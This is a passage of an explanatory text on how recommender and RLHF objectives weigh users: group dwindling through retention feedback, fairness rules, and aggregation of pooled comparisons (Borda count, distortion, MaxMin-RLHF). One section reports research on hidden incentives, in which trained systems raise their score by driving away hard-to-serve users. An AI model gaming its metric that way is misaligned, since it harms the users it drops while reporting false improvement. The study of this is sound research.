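Duplicate accounts for a real person can distort a plain sum, although empty accounts cannot. Suppose Ann has three accounts and Bob has one, and the company records the owner's satisfaction for each account. One policy gives Ann 4 and Bob 8, and another gives Ann 6 and Bob 3. If the company counts each person once, the first policy has the higher total, 12 to 9. If it sums over accounts, the second policy comes out ahead, 21 to 20, because Ann's gain counts three times. Averaging over accounts doesn't change this ranking, since it divides both totals by four. Separability doesn't help either, because it only lets the company ignore accounts whose utility is the same under both policies, and the utility of Ann's extra accounts differs between them.

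The error takes a different form if each account records only part of what its owner receives. A customer who gets nine parcels adds 9 to a sum of parcels, whether they come through one account or are spread evenly over nine. But if the objective is a sum of square roots, spreading them raises the customer's contribution from 3 to 9, although the customer has gained nothing. Each of the nine accounts also appears poorly served, so an objective that favours the worse off will direct more parcels to them. Under maximin, a customer could become the worst-off "user" just by opening more accounts. Objectives that give priority to the badly off, additive or not, therefore depend more than a plain sum does on knowing which accounts belong to the same person.

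A person can also count more than once without having duplicate accounts. *Pessimistic Evaluation* warns that over-represented inputs can dominate an average, as with the speech recogniser's recorded calls. If a company tests a search engine on a random sample of queries, people who search more often count for more. The company can give people equal weight by averaging the scores for each person's queries first and then averaging across people.

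Query and account logs leave out the residents beside the depot, so a company that wants to count everyone it affects has to collect information about people who aren't its customers. An easier step is to fix a list of people before comparing options, merge accounts that belong to the same person, and keep everyone on the list even if they stop using the service.

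## Policies that change who the users are

Suppose a service has three users with utilities of 9, 9 and 3. If the third user leaves, the average rises from 7 to 9 and the total falls from 21 to 18. A company that tracks average utility per user would record an improvement, although it serves nobody better than before.

The effect on the person who left depends on what they do instead. If a rival service is worth 4 to them, they gain by leaving. But suppose an update cut the value of the service to them from 3 to 1, so they left for their best alternative, which is worth 2. They are then 1 unit worse off than before the update, and the total for all three people has fallen from 21 to 20. The average over current users leaves out this loss, while the total over current users overstates it by counting the person's alternative as worth nothing.

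A learning system can repeat this mistake many times, because companies usually retrain it on data from whoever still uses it. If S(π) is the set of people who use the service under policy π, the plain sum is

Σ uᵢ(π), over every person i in S(π)

Each term still depends on one user's utility alone, but the policy now affects which terms the sum contains.

### How a group can dwindle

A speech recogniser that often mishears one accent will lose some speakers with that accent. The next version then has fewer recordings of them to learn from and may mishear the remaining speakers more often. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called this process disparity amplification and modelled it with one equation for each group k:

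λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ(t) is their average loss, such as an error rate. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The number of newcomers per round is bₖ. After each round, the company retrains the system to minimise the average loss over its current users, so each group counts in proportion to its current size.

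If a group's loss settles at R, its size settles at b/(1 − ν(R)), where b is the number of newcomers per round and ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay each round. At that size, arrivals balance departures. If the fraction who leave equals the error rate, then ν(R) = 1 − R and the size is b/R. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 1% error rate settles at 100,000 users, while one with a 2% error rate settles at 50,000. Small differences in quality can therefore produce large differences in group size, even if equally many people from each group try the service.

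In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 per round. The system sorts users' data into two classes with a straight boundary. One boundary is accurate for both groups, so the system starts out fair. One group then becomes slightly smaller by chance. Retraining makes the system more accurate for the larger group and less accurate for the smaller one, which drives away more of the smaller group. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from that group.

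Whether a small lead grows depends on two things: how strongly the groups' shares affect their losses, and how strongly their losses affect who stays. For k groups of equal size with equal loss R, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the equal split is unstable if

ρ > k · (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

Here ρ measures how much a small change in the groups' shares can change their losses through retraining, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function. In the paper's simplest case, the system chooses one number, θ. One group's ideal is −1 and the other's is 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from θ to their ideal. With equal groups, the best choice is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If ν(R) = e^(−R), the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable.

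Suppose 632 people join each group per round, which would keep both groups at about 1,000. If chance changes the sizes to 1,010 and 990, the average ideal, and therefore θ, moves 0.01 towards the larger group. That group's loss falls to 0.98 and the other's rises to 1.02, so retention becomes 37.5% in the larger group and 36.1% in the smaller. After the newcomers arrive, the groups have about 1,011 and 989 members, and the gap has grown from 20 to 22. It keeps growing until θ almost matches the larger group's ideal. By then, the smaller group's loss is close to 4, and only about 2% of its members stay each round.

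The equal split can become stable if users leave more readily. If ν(R) = e^(−2R), so few people stay that the newcomers, who join both groups in equal numbers, outweigh any lead, and a small gap shrinks by about a third each round. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best θ jumps to the larger group's ideal as soon as that group has one extra member, and no retention function can make the equal split stable.

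### When newcomers resemble the current users

The model above assumes a steady flow of newcomers from each group, which limits how far a group can shrink. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform where newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. The platform starts with 495 active users from group A and 505 from group B. In each round, a member of group A has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and a member of group B has a 50% chance. Anyone who receives nothing leaves, and a new user takes their place. The probability that the new user comes from a group equals that group's current share of the platform.

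If the platform makes one decision per user in each round, the first group falls on average to about 470 after one round and 263 after ten, and it keeps shrinking. If half the newcomers came from each group regardless of the current mix, the first group would settle at about 455. The difference in recommendations alone causes a modest imbalance, but recruitment eventually makes the first group nearly disappear. The data also become misleading, because the active users are a biased sample of the people the platform could serve.

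Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, ask how large a majority has to be before a recommender drives out everyone else. Their model has a mainstream group and a niche group. Users visit more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one, and the recommender adjusts much faster than their habits do. If the two groups' features overlap, so that learning about one group misleads the recommender about the other, niche users start to visit less often once the mainstream share of users exceeds

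p* = a₂N / (a₁M + a₂N)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the visiting rates of the mainstream and niche groups, M measures the overlap between the groups' features, and N measures the strength of the niche group's own features. If both groups visit equally often and M is half of N, the threshold is 2/3. If niche users then cut their visits by half and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 1/2, so the decline leads to further decline. Under a further condition on the data, the niche group disengages completely. The two groups never both disengage in the model, because the recommender always serves at least one of them better than chance.

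Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, where users with niche tastes left at a higher rate than other users. This is consistent with the model, but niche listeners might also have left for other reasons, such as a limited catalogue. The researchers suggest balancing the recommender's accuracy across the two groups.

### Giving more weight to large losses

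To balance accuracy between groups, a company must know which group each user belongs to, but a speech service may have no record of its callers' accents. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't need this information. It searches many ways of reweighting the users for the one with the highest average loss, and trains the system to minimise that loss.

The permitted reweightings must lie within a fixed distance of the original data. If every group makes up at least a share α of the users, a distance of (1/α − 1)² allows all the weight to go to any one group. The worst-case average loss is then at least as high as any group's average loss, so keeping it low protects every group. This guarantee still applies after retraining if each group's loss stays below a certain limit, because enough of its members then stay to keep its share above α. Hashimoto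 and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

A program can carry out the method by choosing a threshold η and minimising the average of

(max(loss − η, 0))²

Users whose loss is below η have no weight in training. Above η, a user's weight is proportional to the excess, so with η = 1 a user with a loss of 2 counts five times as much as one with a loss of 1.2. In the example with ideals at −1 and 1, this threshold makes θ = 0 the best choice regardless of group sizes, since both groups then have a loss of 1 and any other choice pushes one of them above it. If one group becomes larger by chance, its lead no longer affects how the system treats anyone, so the lead fades. A less suitable threshold still helps. With η = 0.5 and a split of 90% to 10%, the best θ is about −0.19, while minimizing the ordinary average would give −0.8.

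The ideal η depends on every user's loss, but once the designers set it, this objective is additive, so they can train on a sum with one term per user. An additive objective can therefore prevent a group from shrinking if it penalises large losses steeply enough.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on the example with two groups and a straight boundary, with η fixed at 0.95. Under ordinary training, accuracy for the shrinking group fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust method kept it at about 80%. The robust method maintained 75% accuracy even for a group that made up only 1% of the data.

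They also tested autocomplete systems on people. They trained the systems with either the ordinary or the robust objective on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of each dialect. They then recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

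The researchers used these answers in their retention equation to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 3.7 with the ordinary objective and 4.0 with the robust one, and the share of users who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Results for the majority dialect were slightly worse. If those retention rates held, the minority group would eventually be twice as large under the robust objective, because the share of users leaving would be half as large (b/0.15 instead of b/0.3). But a survey answer is weaker evidence than an actual departure, and the researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers may not have typed as they normally would.

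The robust method requires designers to guess the size of the smallest group, and a low guess makes the objective depend on a few very large losses. Some of those losses may come from corrupted data or an attacker, and the method cannot distinguish them from the losses of a neglected minority. If losses vary more within groups than between them, the method may also concentrate on unlucky members of a group that does well overall. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

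### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

A company that does know its users' groups could impose a fairness rule each time it retrains. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied whether this keeps both groups on board. Their system gives each person a score and says yes to everyone above a threshold, which may differ between two groups. It minimises the total number of errors subject to one of four rules:

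- The threshold is the same for both groups.
- The rate of false positives is the same, one version of a rule called equal opportunity.
- The share of people who get a yes is the same, a rule called statistical parity.
- The average loss is the same.

When people leave because of errors, the first three rules can make the imbalance worse. The system still minimises total errors, so as a group grows, the thresholds move in its favour, more of its members stay, and it grows further. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a change in the groups' shares continues in the same direction until the thresholds settle. In the long run, the ratio of group a to group b is

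(βₐ / β_b) · (1 − π_b) / (1 − πₐ)

where β is the number of newcomers and π is the retention rate. With equal arrivals and retention rates of 90% and 60%, one group ends up four times as large as the other. In their simulations, one group came to dominate under each of these three rules, even in cases where more people from the other group were joining.

Equal average losses gave equal retention, so the ratio between the groups stayed the same as the ratio of their arrivals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave. Loan applicants, for example, may leave because of rejections rather than errors, and a rule that equalises errors could then fail. Designers who have a model of why people leave can search for thresholds that keep the groups' long-run ratio as close as possible to their arrival ratio.

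Preserving the ratio can still reduce the total number of users. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 people per round and lose a share of their users equal to their error rates, which are 10% and 40%. The groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users. If the only way to equalise the rates is to set both at 35%, each group settles at about 2,857. The worse-served group gains about 357 users, and the other loses more than 7,000.

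Research on other kinds of decisions has found similar problems. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of the field is that fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

Another approach is to maximise retention directly. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, found that users of a large dating platform were much more likely to leave within a month if they had few matches, and that the first few matches made the most difference. They argue that equal exposure would retain users only by chance, because users differ in how many matches they need. Their algorithm estimates a retention curve for each user, then recommends the profiles that most increase the combined probability that the person browsing and the people in the profiles will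 stay. It retained more users than the alternatives in tests on synthetic data and data from a dating platform.

This objective is also additive, and because each curve flattens out, it tends to favour people with few matches. But it favours the people whose decision to stay or leave is most likely to change with another match, and they may not be the worst off. For example, a match that raises one person's chance of staying from 50% to 70% takes priority over one that raises another's from 10% to 15%. Retention is also an imperfect measure of welfare on a dating platform, because some people leave after finding a partner.

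### When losing users raises the score

Users may leave as a side effect of training, and their departure can raise a system's score. A recommender that predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for one type of user and 50% for another averages 70% if the two types are equally common. If the second type leaves, the recommender's average accuracy rises to 90%, even though its predictions are no better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training leads a system to raise its score by changing who its users are. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the training method would tend to produce that behaviour, given enough data and a large enough model. It is pursued if the trained system behaves that way. For example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users can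 be present in a recommender but remain hidden, because the training method adjusts each recommendation only for its immediate result.

In one of two small tests for hidden incentives, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2 but raises the reward at the next step by 1. The designers set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary training almost always produced this result.

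Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often changed the result. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the delayed rewards, so they scored well and were copied. More learners and more frequent copying made cooperation more common. The immediate reward was the same as before, so the change came from the training method. Q-learning, a standard method that involves no copying, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current action was usually the same as its previous one, so it credited the current action with the delayed reward.

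Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. The user base typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the user base and the users' interests changed faster. The change was greater only at accuracies above 60%. At lower accuracies, population-based training changed the users less than ordinary training did.

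The simulation shows that changing how a recommender is trained can produce new behaviour even when the score stays the same, and that this behaviour may not appear until the system is accurate enough. A company could therefore test a weak version of its recommender, find no problem, and run into one later. The simulation does not show that real recommenders drive people away, because the researchers built the effect of articles on loyalty into it.

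As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would receive any delayed benefit. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### A plain sum can also neglect the future

The plain sum gives users only limited protection, though it might seem to protect them better than an average does because losing a user with positive utility lowers it. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) shows why this protection is limited. It models a platform such as a video service, with several groups of viewers and several groups of providers who make the videos. Viewers stay if the videos satisfy them, providers stay if enough viewers see their work, and a larger group of providers makes better videos.

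In their model, viewer group k gets utility qₖₗ from provider group l:

qₖₗ = bₖₗ + fₖₗ(λₗ)

The first part is a fixed match between the group's tastes and the provider's subject. The second part rises with the number of providers, λₗ. The satisfaction sₖ of viewer group k is the average of these utilities, weighted by how often the platform shows it each provider group. The number of viewers then moves part of the way towards a level that depends on their satisfaction:

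λₖ(t + 1) = (1 − ηₖ) · λₖ(t) + ηₖ · λ̄ₖ(sₖ)

Here ηₖ is the speed of adjustment, and λ̄ₖ(sₖ) is the number of viewers that satisfaction level sₖ can sustain. Providers follow the same rule, with exposure in place of satisfaction. The platform's welfare is the plain sum of viewers' satisfaction, λₖsₖ added up over the viewer groups.

A greedy policy maximises this sum for the people on the platform now. Suppose there is one group of viewers, and their number moves towards 50 times the satisfaction each of them gets. A sports channel always gives each viewer 2. A new science channel gives 1, but would give 4 if a steady audience allowed it to grow. The greedy policy always shows sports, which sustains 100 viewers and a welfare of 200 per round. Showing science would lower welfare at first, but would eventually sustain 200 viewers and a welfare of 800 per round.

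Kiyohara and colleagues divide a policy's shortfall into two main parts. Policy regret is the loss from recommendations that are not the best for the current population. Population regret is the loss from having a worse population than the best policy would have built. In the example, the greedy policy has no policy regret, since sports is the best choice for the current channels, but its population regret eventually reaches 600 per round.

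The objective in this model is additive, but viewers' treatments are linked because each viewer's choices help keep providers in business for everyone else. Boutilier and colleagues made a similar point with the creator who left after attracting fewer than four users. Kiyohara and colleagues add that both sides of the platform can grow, so a platform that neglects the future can also fail to attract people who would otherwise have joined.

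Kiyohara and colleagues compare the greedy policy with policies that show a random provider some fraction of the time. They prove that the greedy policy is optimal, at least approximately, if all the effects of population are linear and all groups of providers improve with numbers in the same way. It can fail if one group improves faster than another, as in the example, or if improvement levels off.

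Their alternative, the look-ahead policy, estimates the populations that each set of recommendations would lead to and chooses the set with the highest welfare at those populations. In a synthetic test with 20 groups on each side, it achieved higher welfare than the greedy policy over 200 steps. It also increased the number of providers, which the greedy policy reduced.

The results were closer on KuaiRec, a set of about 4.7 million records of how long 1,411 people watched 3,326 videos. The greedy policy beat random recommendations, and the look-ahead policy eventually did about as well as the greedy one. A mixture with a 60% weight on looking ahead did best. The test used real viewers' tastes but simulated all the arrivals and departures, so it is weak evidence of how much a real platform would gain by planning ahead.

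### What to do about departures

The simplest safeguard is to fix the list of people in advance and score every policy on the same list. In the opening example, the user with a utility of 3 still counts after leaving. This removes the reward for driving people away, but if the company never updates the list, the score gives it no reason to serve people who arrive later.

A fixed list also does not supply data about people who have left. Suppose two groups were once equal in size, and one now has 2,000 users and the other 100,000. Giving the groups equal weight in training means counting each record from the smaller group 50 times as much as one from the larger. A few unusual records can then have a large effect on the system.

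Companies can also include users who leave in the score, counting whatever they received before leaving. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) defines welfare as the average number of recommendations each user likes, and a single dislike ends the user's session. If half the users like ten items before leaving and the other half like two, the average is 6, whereas counting only those who stayed longest would give 10. This average is easy to calculate, but it assigns no value to anything people do after leaving, so it can reward a service for keeping people who would be better off elsewhere. To learn how leavers fare, a company has to contact some of them, and those who reply may not be typical.

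A guaranteed minimum can prevent departures. Maximin and the robust method do this indirectly, by concentrating on users with the worst results. De Pasquale and colleagues consider explicit minimums for creators, whose departure would harm the users who like their work. In their example, two groups, each of 100 users, value a mainstream creator at 0.9, and the second of these groups also values a niche creator at 0.4. A third group, of ten users, values the niche creator at 0.9, the mainstream creator at 0.2 and a third creator at 0.1. No one else values the third creator. Creators are likely to leave if they receive less than about 10% of all recommendations.

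One rule guarantees every creator the same minimum share of recommendations, and another guarantees a share proportional to how much users value the creator's work. The table gives the results assuming that each user receives one recommendation, 10% is a sharp cutoff, and each rule is just strict enough to keep the niche creator.

| Policy | Total utility | Utility per member of the small group |
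|---|---|---|
| Everyone's favourite, before anyone leaves | 189 | 0.9 |
| Everyone's favourite, after the niche creator leaves | 182 | 0.2 |
| Equal minimum for every creator | 164.6 | 0.9 |
| Minimum in proportion to value | 183.2 | 0.9 |

The equal minimum causes a large loss because the platform has to send 21 users to a creator whom almost nobody values. The proportional minimum causes a much smaller loss, and its long-run total is slightly higher than if the niche creator had left. Most of the remaining loss falls on 11 members of the second large group, who see the niche creator instead of their favourite. Boutilier and colleagues note that a platform can spread such a loss by matching users to creators at random, so that the same people don't always bear it. De Pasquale and colleagues add that the proportional rule is not always better, since a creator with little appeal may be the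 only source of a particular viewpoint.

The most ambitious remedy is to plan for the long-run population. De Pasquale and colleagues express this as maximising

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

where Uₜ is the score in round t and γ discounts later rounds. Each round's recommendations affect how many people from each group are active in the next. Such a plan may give a disadvantaged group more than its immediate engagement would justify, because its members will then stay. The main cost is information. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, existing methods need either a known model of how decisions change the population or permission to experiment at random, and random experiments give some users worse service while the system learns.

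Long-run planning can also worsen the problem that Krueger and colleagues studied. A system that plans months ahead accounts for how its recommendations change the user base, so any incentive to change it is no longer hidden. If the score is an average over current users, the best plan may be to lose the people who are hardest to serve. A sum over current users still rewards replacing a user who scores 3 with a newcomer who scores 5, whatever happens to the user who leaves. A company can plan for the long run and still reduce both incentives if it scores its whole constituency, using an estimate of how well off people are without the service. It then has to keep collecting information about people who have left or never joined.

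## Language models trained on many people's feedback

Companies that train chatbots rarely have a number for each user's utility, so they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that a person picks answer a over answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, an answer has a 50% chance of being picked if the two scores are equal and a 73% chance if its score is higher by 1. The designers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original language model.

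The choices come from many people, but each answer gets only one score, as if a single person had made all the choices. Training on the pooled choices doesn't in general maximise the sum of those people's utilities.

### What pooled comparisons measure

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B by 5. B is better by 1.4 units on average, so the utilitarian sum is higher for B. If raters always pick their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher learned reward. If they choose with the logistic noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it less than 1% of the time. A then wins about 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher learned reward.

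Noise in raters' choices helps here because inconsistent choices indicate a weak preference. But a rater who prefers B by 5 already picks it 99% of the time, so an even stronger preference would hardly change the data. The learned gap between B and A is only 0.24, compared with a true average of 1.4. If every preference were 1.7 times as strong, A would win 51% of comparisons, although the sum of preferences would still favour B.

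Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what pooled training computes when there are many possible answers. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the learned rewards rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer, and the name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the best fit must satisfy

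Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

for every answer a. Both sums run over all answers b, and p(a, b) is the share of raters who pick a over b, with an answer counting as half a win against itself. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. Since the left side rises with r(a), an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and in each pairwise comparison raters pick the answer they rank higher. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. With C, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins an average of 70%, from 40% against A and 100% against C. Adding C moves B ahead of A, even though every rater prefers B to C.

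Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when raters always pick the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across raters. A rater's percentile for an answer is roughly the share of answers that the rater likes less. Pooled training therefore has an additive objective for a fixed list of answers. This objective differs from the utilitarian sum because it counts a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile equally for a rater who cares a great deal and one who barely cares.

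One example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grant to afford college lose a lot.

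The learned ranking matches average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant breaks this condition because opinions about it differ more than opinions about other topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. For example, suppose raters always pick their favourite and 60% pick A. Those who pick A might prefer it by 1 point while the rest prefer B by 5, or the strengths might be reversed. B has the higher average utility in the first case and A in the second, but the comparisons are the same.

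### How far training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a rater picks a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), so a larger β means more decisive raters. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

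(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Recruiting more raters does not lower it.

To see why, suppose β = 5 and there are many possible answers. One of them is worth 1 to about 20% of raters and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the other 80% and nothing to the 20%. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. A method that relies on these comparisons can only guess which answer is special, and it will usually pick one with an average utility of 0.08, about two-fifths of what was possible.

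Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. If it can choose any answer, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 for β = 5. If it must stay close to the original model, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose again that β = 5, and that there are three answers, X, Y and Z. For 97% of raters, X has a utility of 0.2, Y has 0 and Z has 1. For the other 3%, Y has a utility of 1 and X and Z have 0. Nearly all comparisons involve Z, and raters prefer Y to Z slightly more often than they prefer X to Z (3.6% against 3.2% of the time), so Y gets a higher reward than X. If the original model almost never produces Z, RLHF must in effect choose between X and Y, and it picks Y, although X's average utility is more than six times Y's.

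A method called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure and achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate of one mix over another is at most

1/2 + β · (v/4 − ℓw), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

and v and w are the average utilities of the two mixes. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against the mix with the highest average utility, so v/4 must be at least ℓw. The ratio w/v is then at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above. This is still only a worst-case guarantee. In the first example, if raters always pick their favourite, Nash learning chooses A, just as RLHF does.

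Losses on real data seem to be moderate. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, if raters always pick their favourite and contribute equally to every question, RLHF does as well for each person as a system that answers each question the way a randomly drawn rater would. On four sets of human choices, they calculated that average welfare under such a system falls short of the utilitarian optimum by 16% for kidney allocation, 26% for chatbot answers, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems. These figures measure welfare relative to choosing at random, so they are not directly comparable with distortion. They also depend on the trained model keeping some randomness, whereas a company may push its model towards the highest-scoring answer.

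### A partial repair

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) traces part of the problem to how the standard fit weights raters. The paper assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the feature differences within pairs follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, the fit recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences that gives the least weight to the raters with the firmest preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the rater's probability of picking the first answer. This quantity is 0.25 for a pair on which the rater is undecided and about 0.01 for one on which the rater is 99% sure.

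The sign estimator changes one step of the training. The standard method fits a model to how often each answer wins, while the sign estimator fits it only to which answer in a pair wins more often. This ranks answers correctly by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every rater who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. For utilities that are weighted sums of features, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

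The researchers tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without assuming symmetry. The angle between the learned and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the two differed fell from 12% to 8%. This is a useful gain for a small change, but most of the error remained.

The sign estimator cannot help when there are only two answers, because both methods then rank the answer with more wins higher. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer one answer by a margin of 1 and 30% prefer the other by a margin of M. The first answer wins at least 51% of comparisons, however large M is. The Pell Grant is a similar case, because a few people care far more than everyone else, so the symmetry assumption fails.

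### Merging groups of raters

Companies often pool feedback from several groups. If novices' feedback and experts' feedback each lead to the same answer, it seems that the pooled feedback should too. Voting theorists call this requirement consistency. In its full form, which allows for ties, if any options win in both of two separate electorates, exactly those options should win when the electorates are merged.

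H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that the consistency requirement nearly determines the voting rule. A rule that uses voters' rankings and treats all voters alike and all options alike satisfies consistency and a continuity condition if and only if it is a positional scoring rule. The continuity condition requires that if an electorate chooses a single winner, enough copies of that electorate can outvote any other. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) defines positional scoring rules as those that give a fixed number of points to each voter's first choice, another number to the second choice, and so on, and select the option with the most points. Plurality voting gives one point to the first choice and none to the rest. With m options, Borda gives m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0.

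Like the Debreu–Gorman theorem, Young's theorem shows that a condition about groups of people forces the rule to be a sum with one term per person. Sums satisfy consistency because if A has the highest total in each of two groups, it also has the highest total in the combined group. Gini welfare can violate consistency. For two users, it ranks the profile (2, 10) under option A above (3, 6) under option B, as shown earlier. A third user who gets 5.1 from A and 5 from B also does better with A. But for all three users, Gini welfare is 3.92 for A and 4.00 for B, so it ranks B higher for the combined group even though it ranks A higher for the pair and for the third user alone.

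Pooled RLHF ranks answers by Borda count, so merging groups that agree on the best answer is safe as long as every group compares the same pairs equally often. Otherwise, the merged data can rank a different answer first. Suppose a company compares two new answers, A and B, with an old one. Novices prefer A to the old answer 95% of the time and prefer B to it 90% of the time. Experts prefer A to the old answer 60% of the time and B 52% of the time. Each group's own data put A first. But if the company shows A to 100 novices and 900 experts, and B to 900 novices and 100 experts, A wins 63.5% of its comparisons and B wins 86.2%, so the pooled reward model puts B first.

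Consistency doesn't determine what should happen when groups disagree. The result then depends on how many raters each group has, so a company can change its chatbot's behaviour by recruiting more raters from one group.

### Other objectives

An early alternative was MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 because they thought RLHF could fit the majority's preferences and leave out a minority's. It estimates a separate reward model for each of several groups of raters, then trains one policy to maximise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. This is a maximin objective, so it is population-level and doesn't depend on the size of each group.

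Siththaranjan and colleagues take a related approach that doesn't require knowing the groups. Their reward model estimates a distribution of scores for each answer, and designers can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of this distribution. They tested it on feedback from raters who had judged either how helpful or how harmless answers were, but the training data didn't record which instruction applied. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for one version of the new method. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

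Alamdari and colleagues object to adding up people's reward functions because the result depends on the units of each person's rewards. They instead use each user's ranking of the policies. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of all policies a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a user is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies the user likes less. Its Borda count is the sum of these shares over all users.

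They also adapt two fairness rules to this setting. Under the proportional veto core, a group with x% of the users can veto about x% of the policies. Quantile fairness aims for a policy that ranks as high as possible in every user's ordering. In their experiments, quantile fairness looked especially appealing. But these methods don't account for how strong people's preferences are, so a student who needs the Pell Grant gets no extra weight for having more at stake.

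Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the sum of users' utilities but limit the harm to any individual. They describe a model by its impact, a list of numbers that records how strongly its choices favour each feature of the answers. To find a user's utility, they multiply each number by how much the user values that feature and add up the results. Random choice has a utility of zero. The possible impacts form a convex set, so designers can use standard linear optimisation to maximise the sum while keeping each user's utility above a floor. The solution also maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight only on users whose utility would otherwise fall below their floor. Raising every floor to the highest level that all users can reach together gives maximin.

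The table applies these objectives to the first example. The larger group gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, the smaller group gets 5 from B and 0 from A, and raters always pick their favourite. The model can randomise between the two answers. The rows for the utilitarian sum, MaxMin-RLHF and the harm floor assume that the designers know the utilities.

| Objective | Probability of A | Larger group's utility | Smaller group's utility | Average |
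|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
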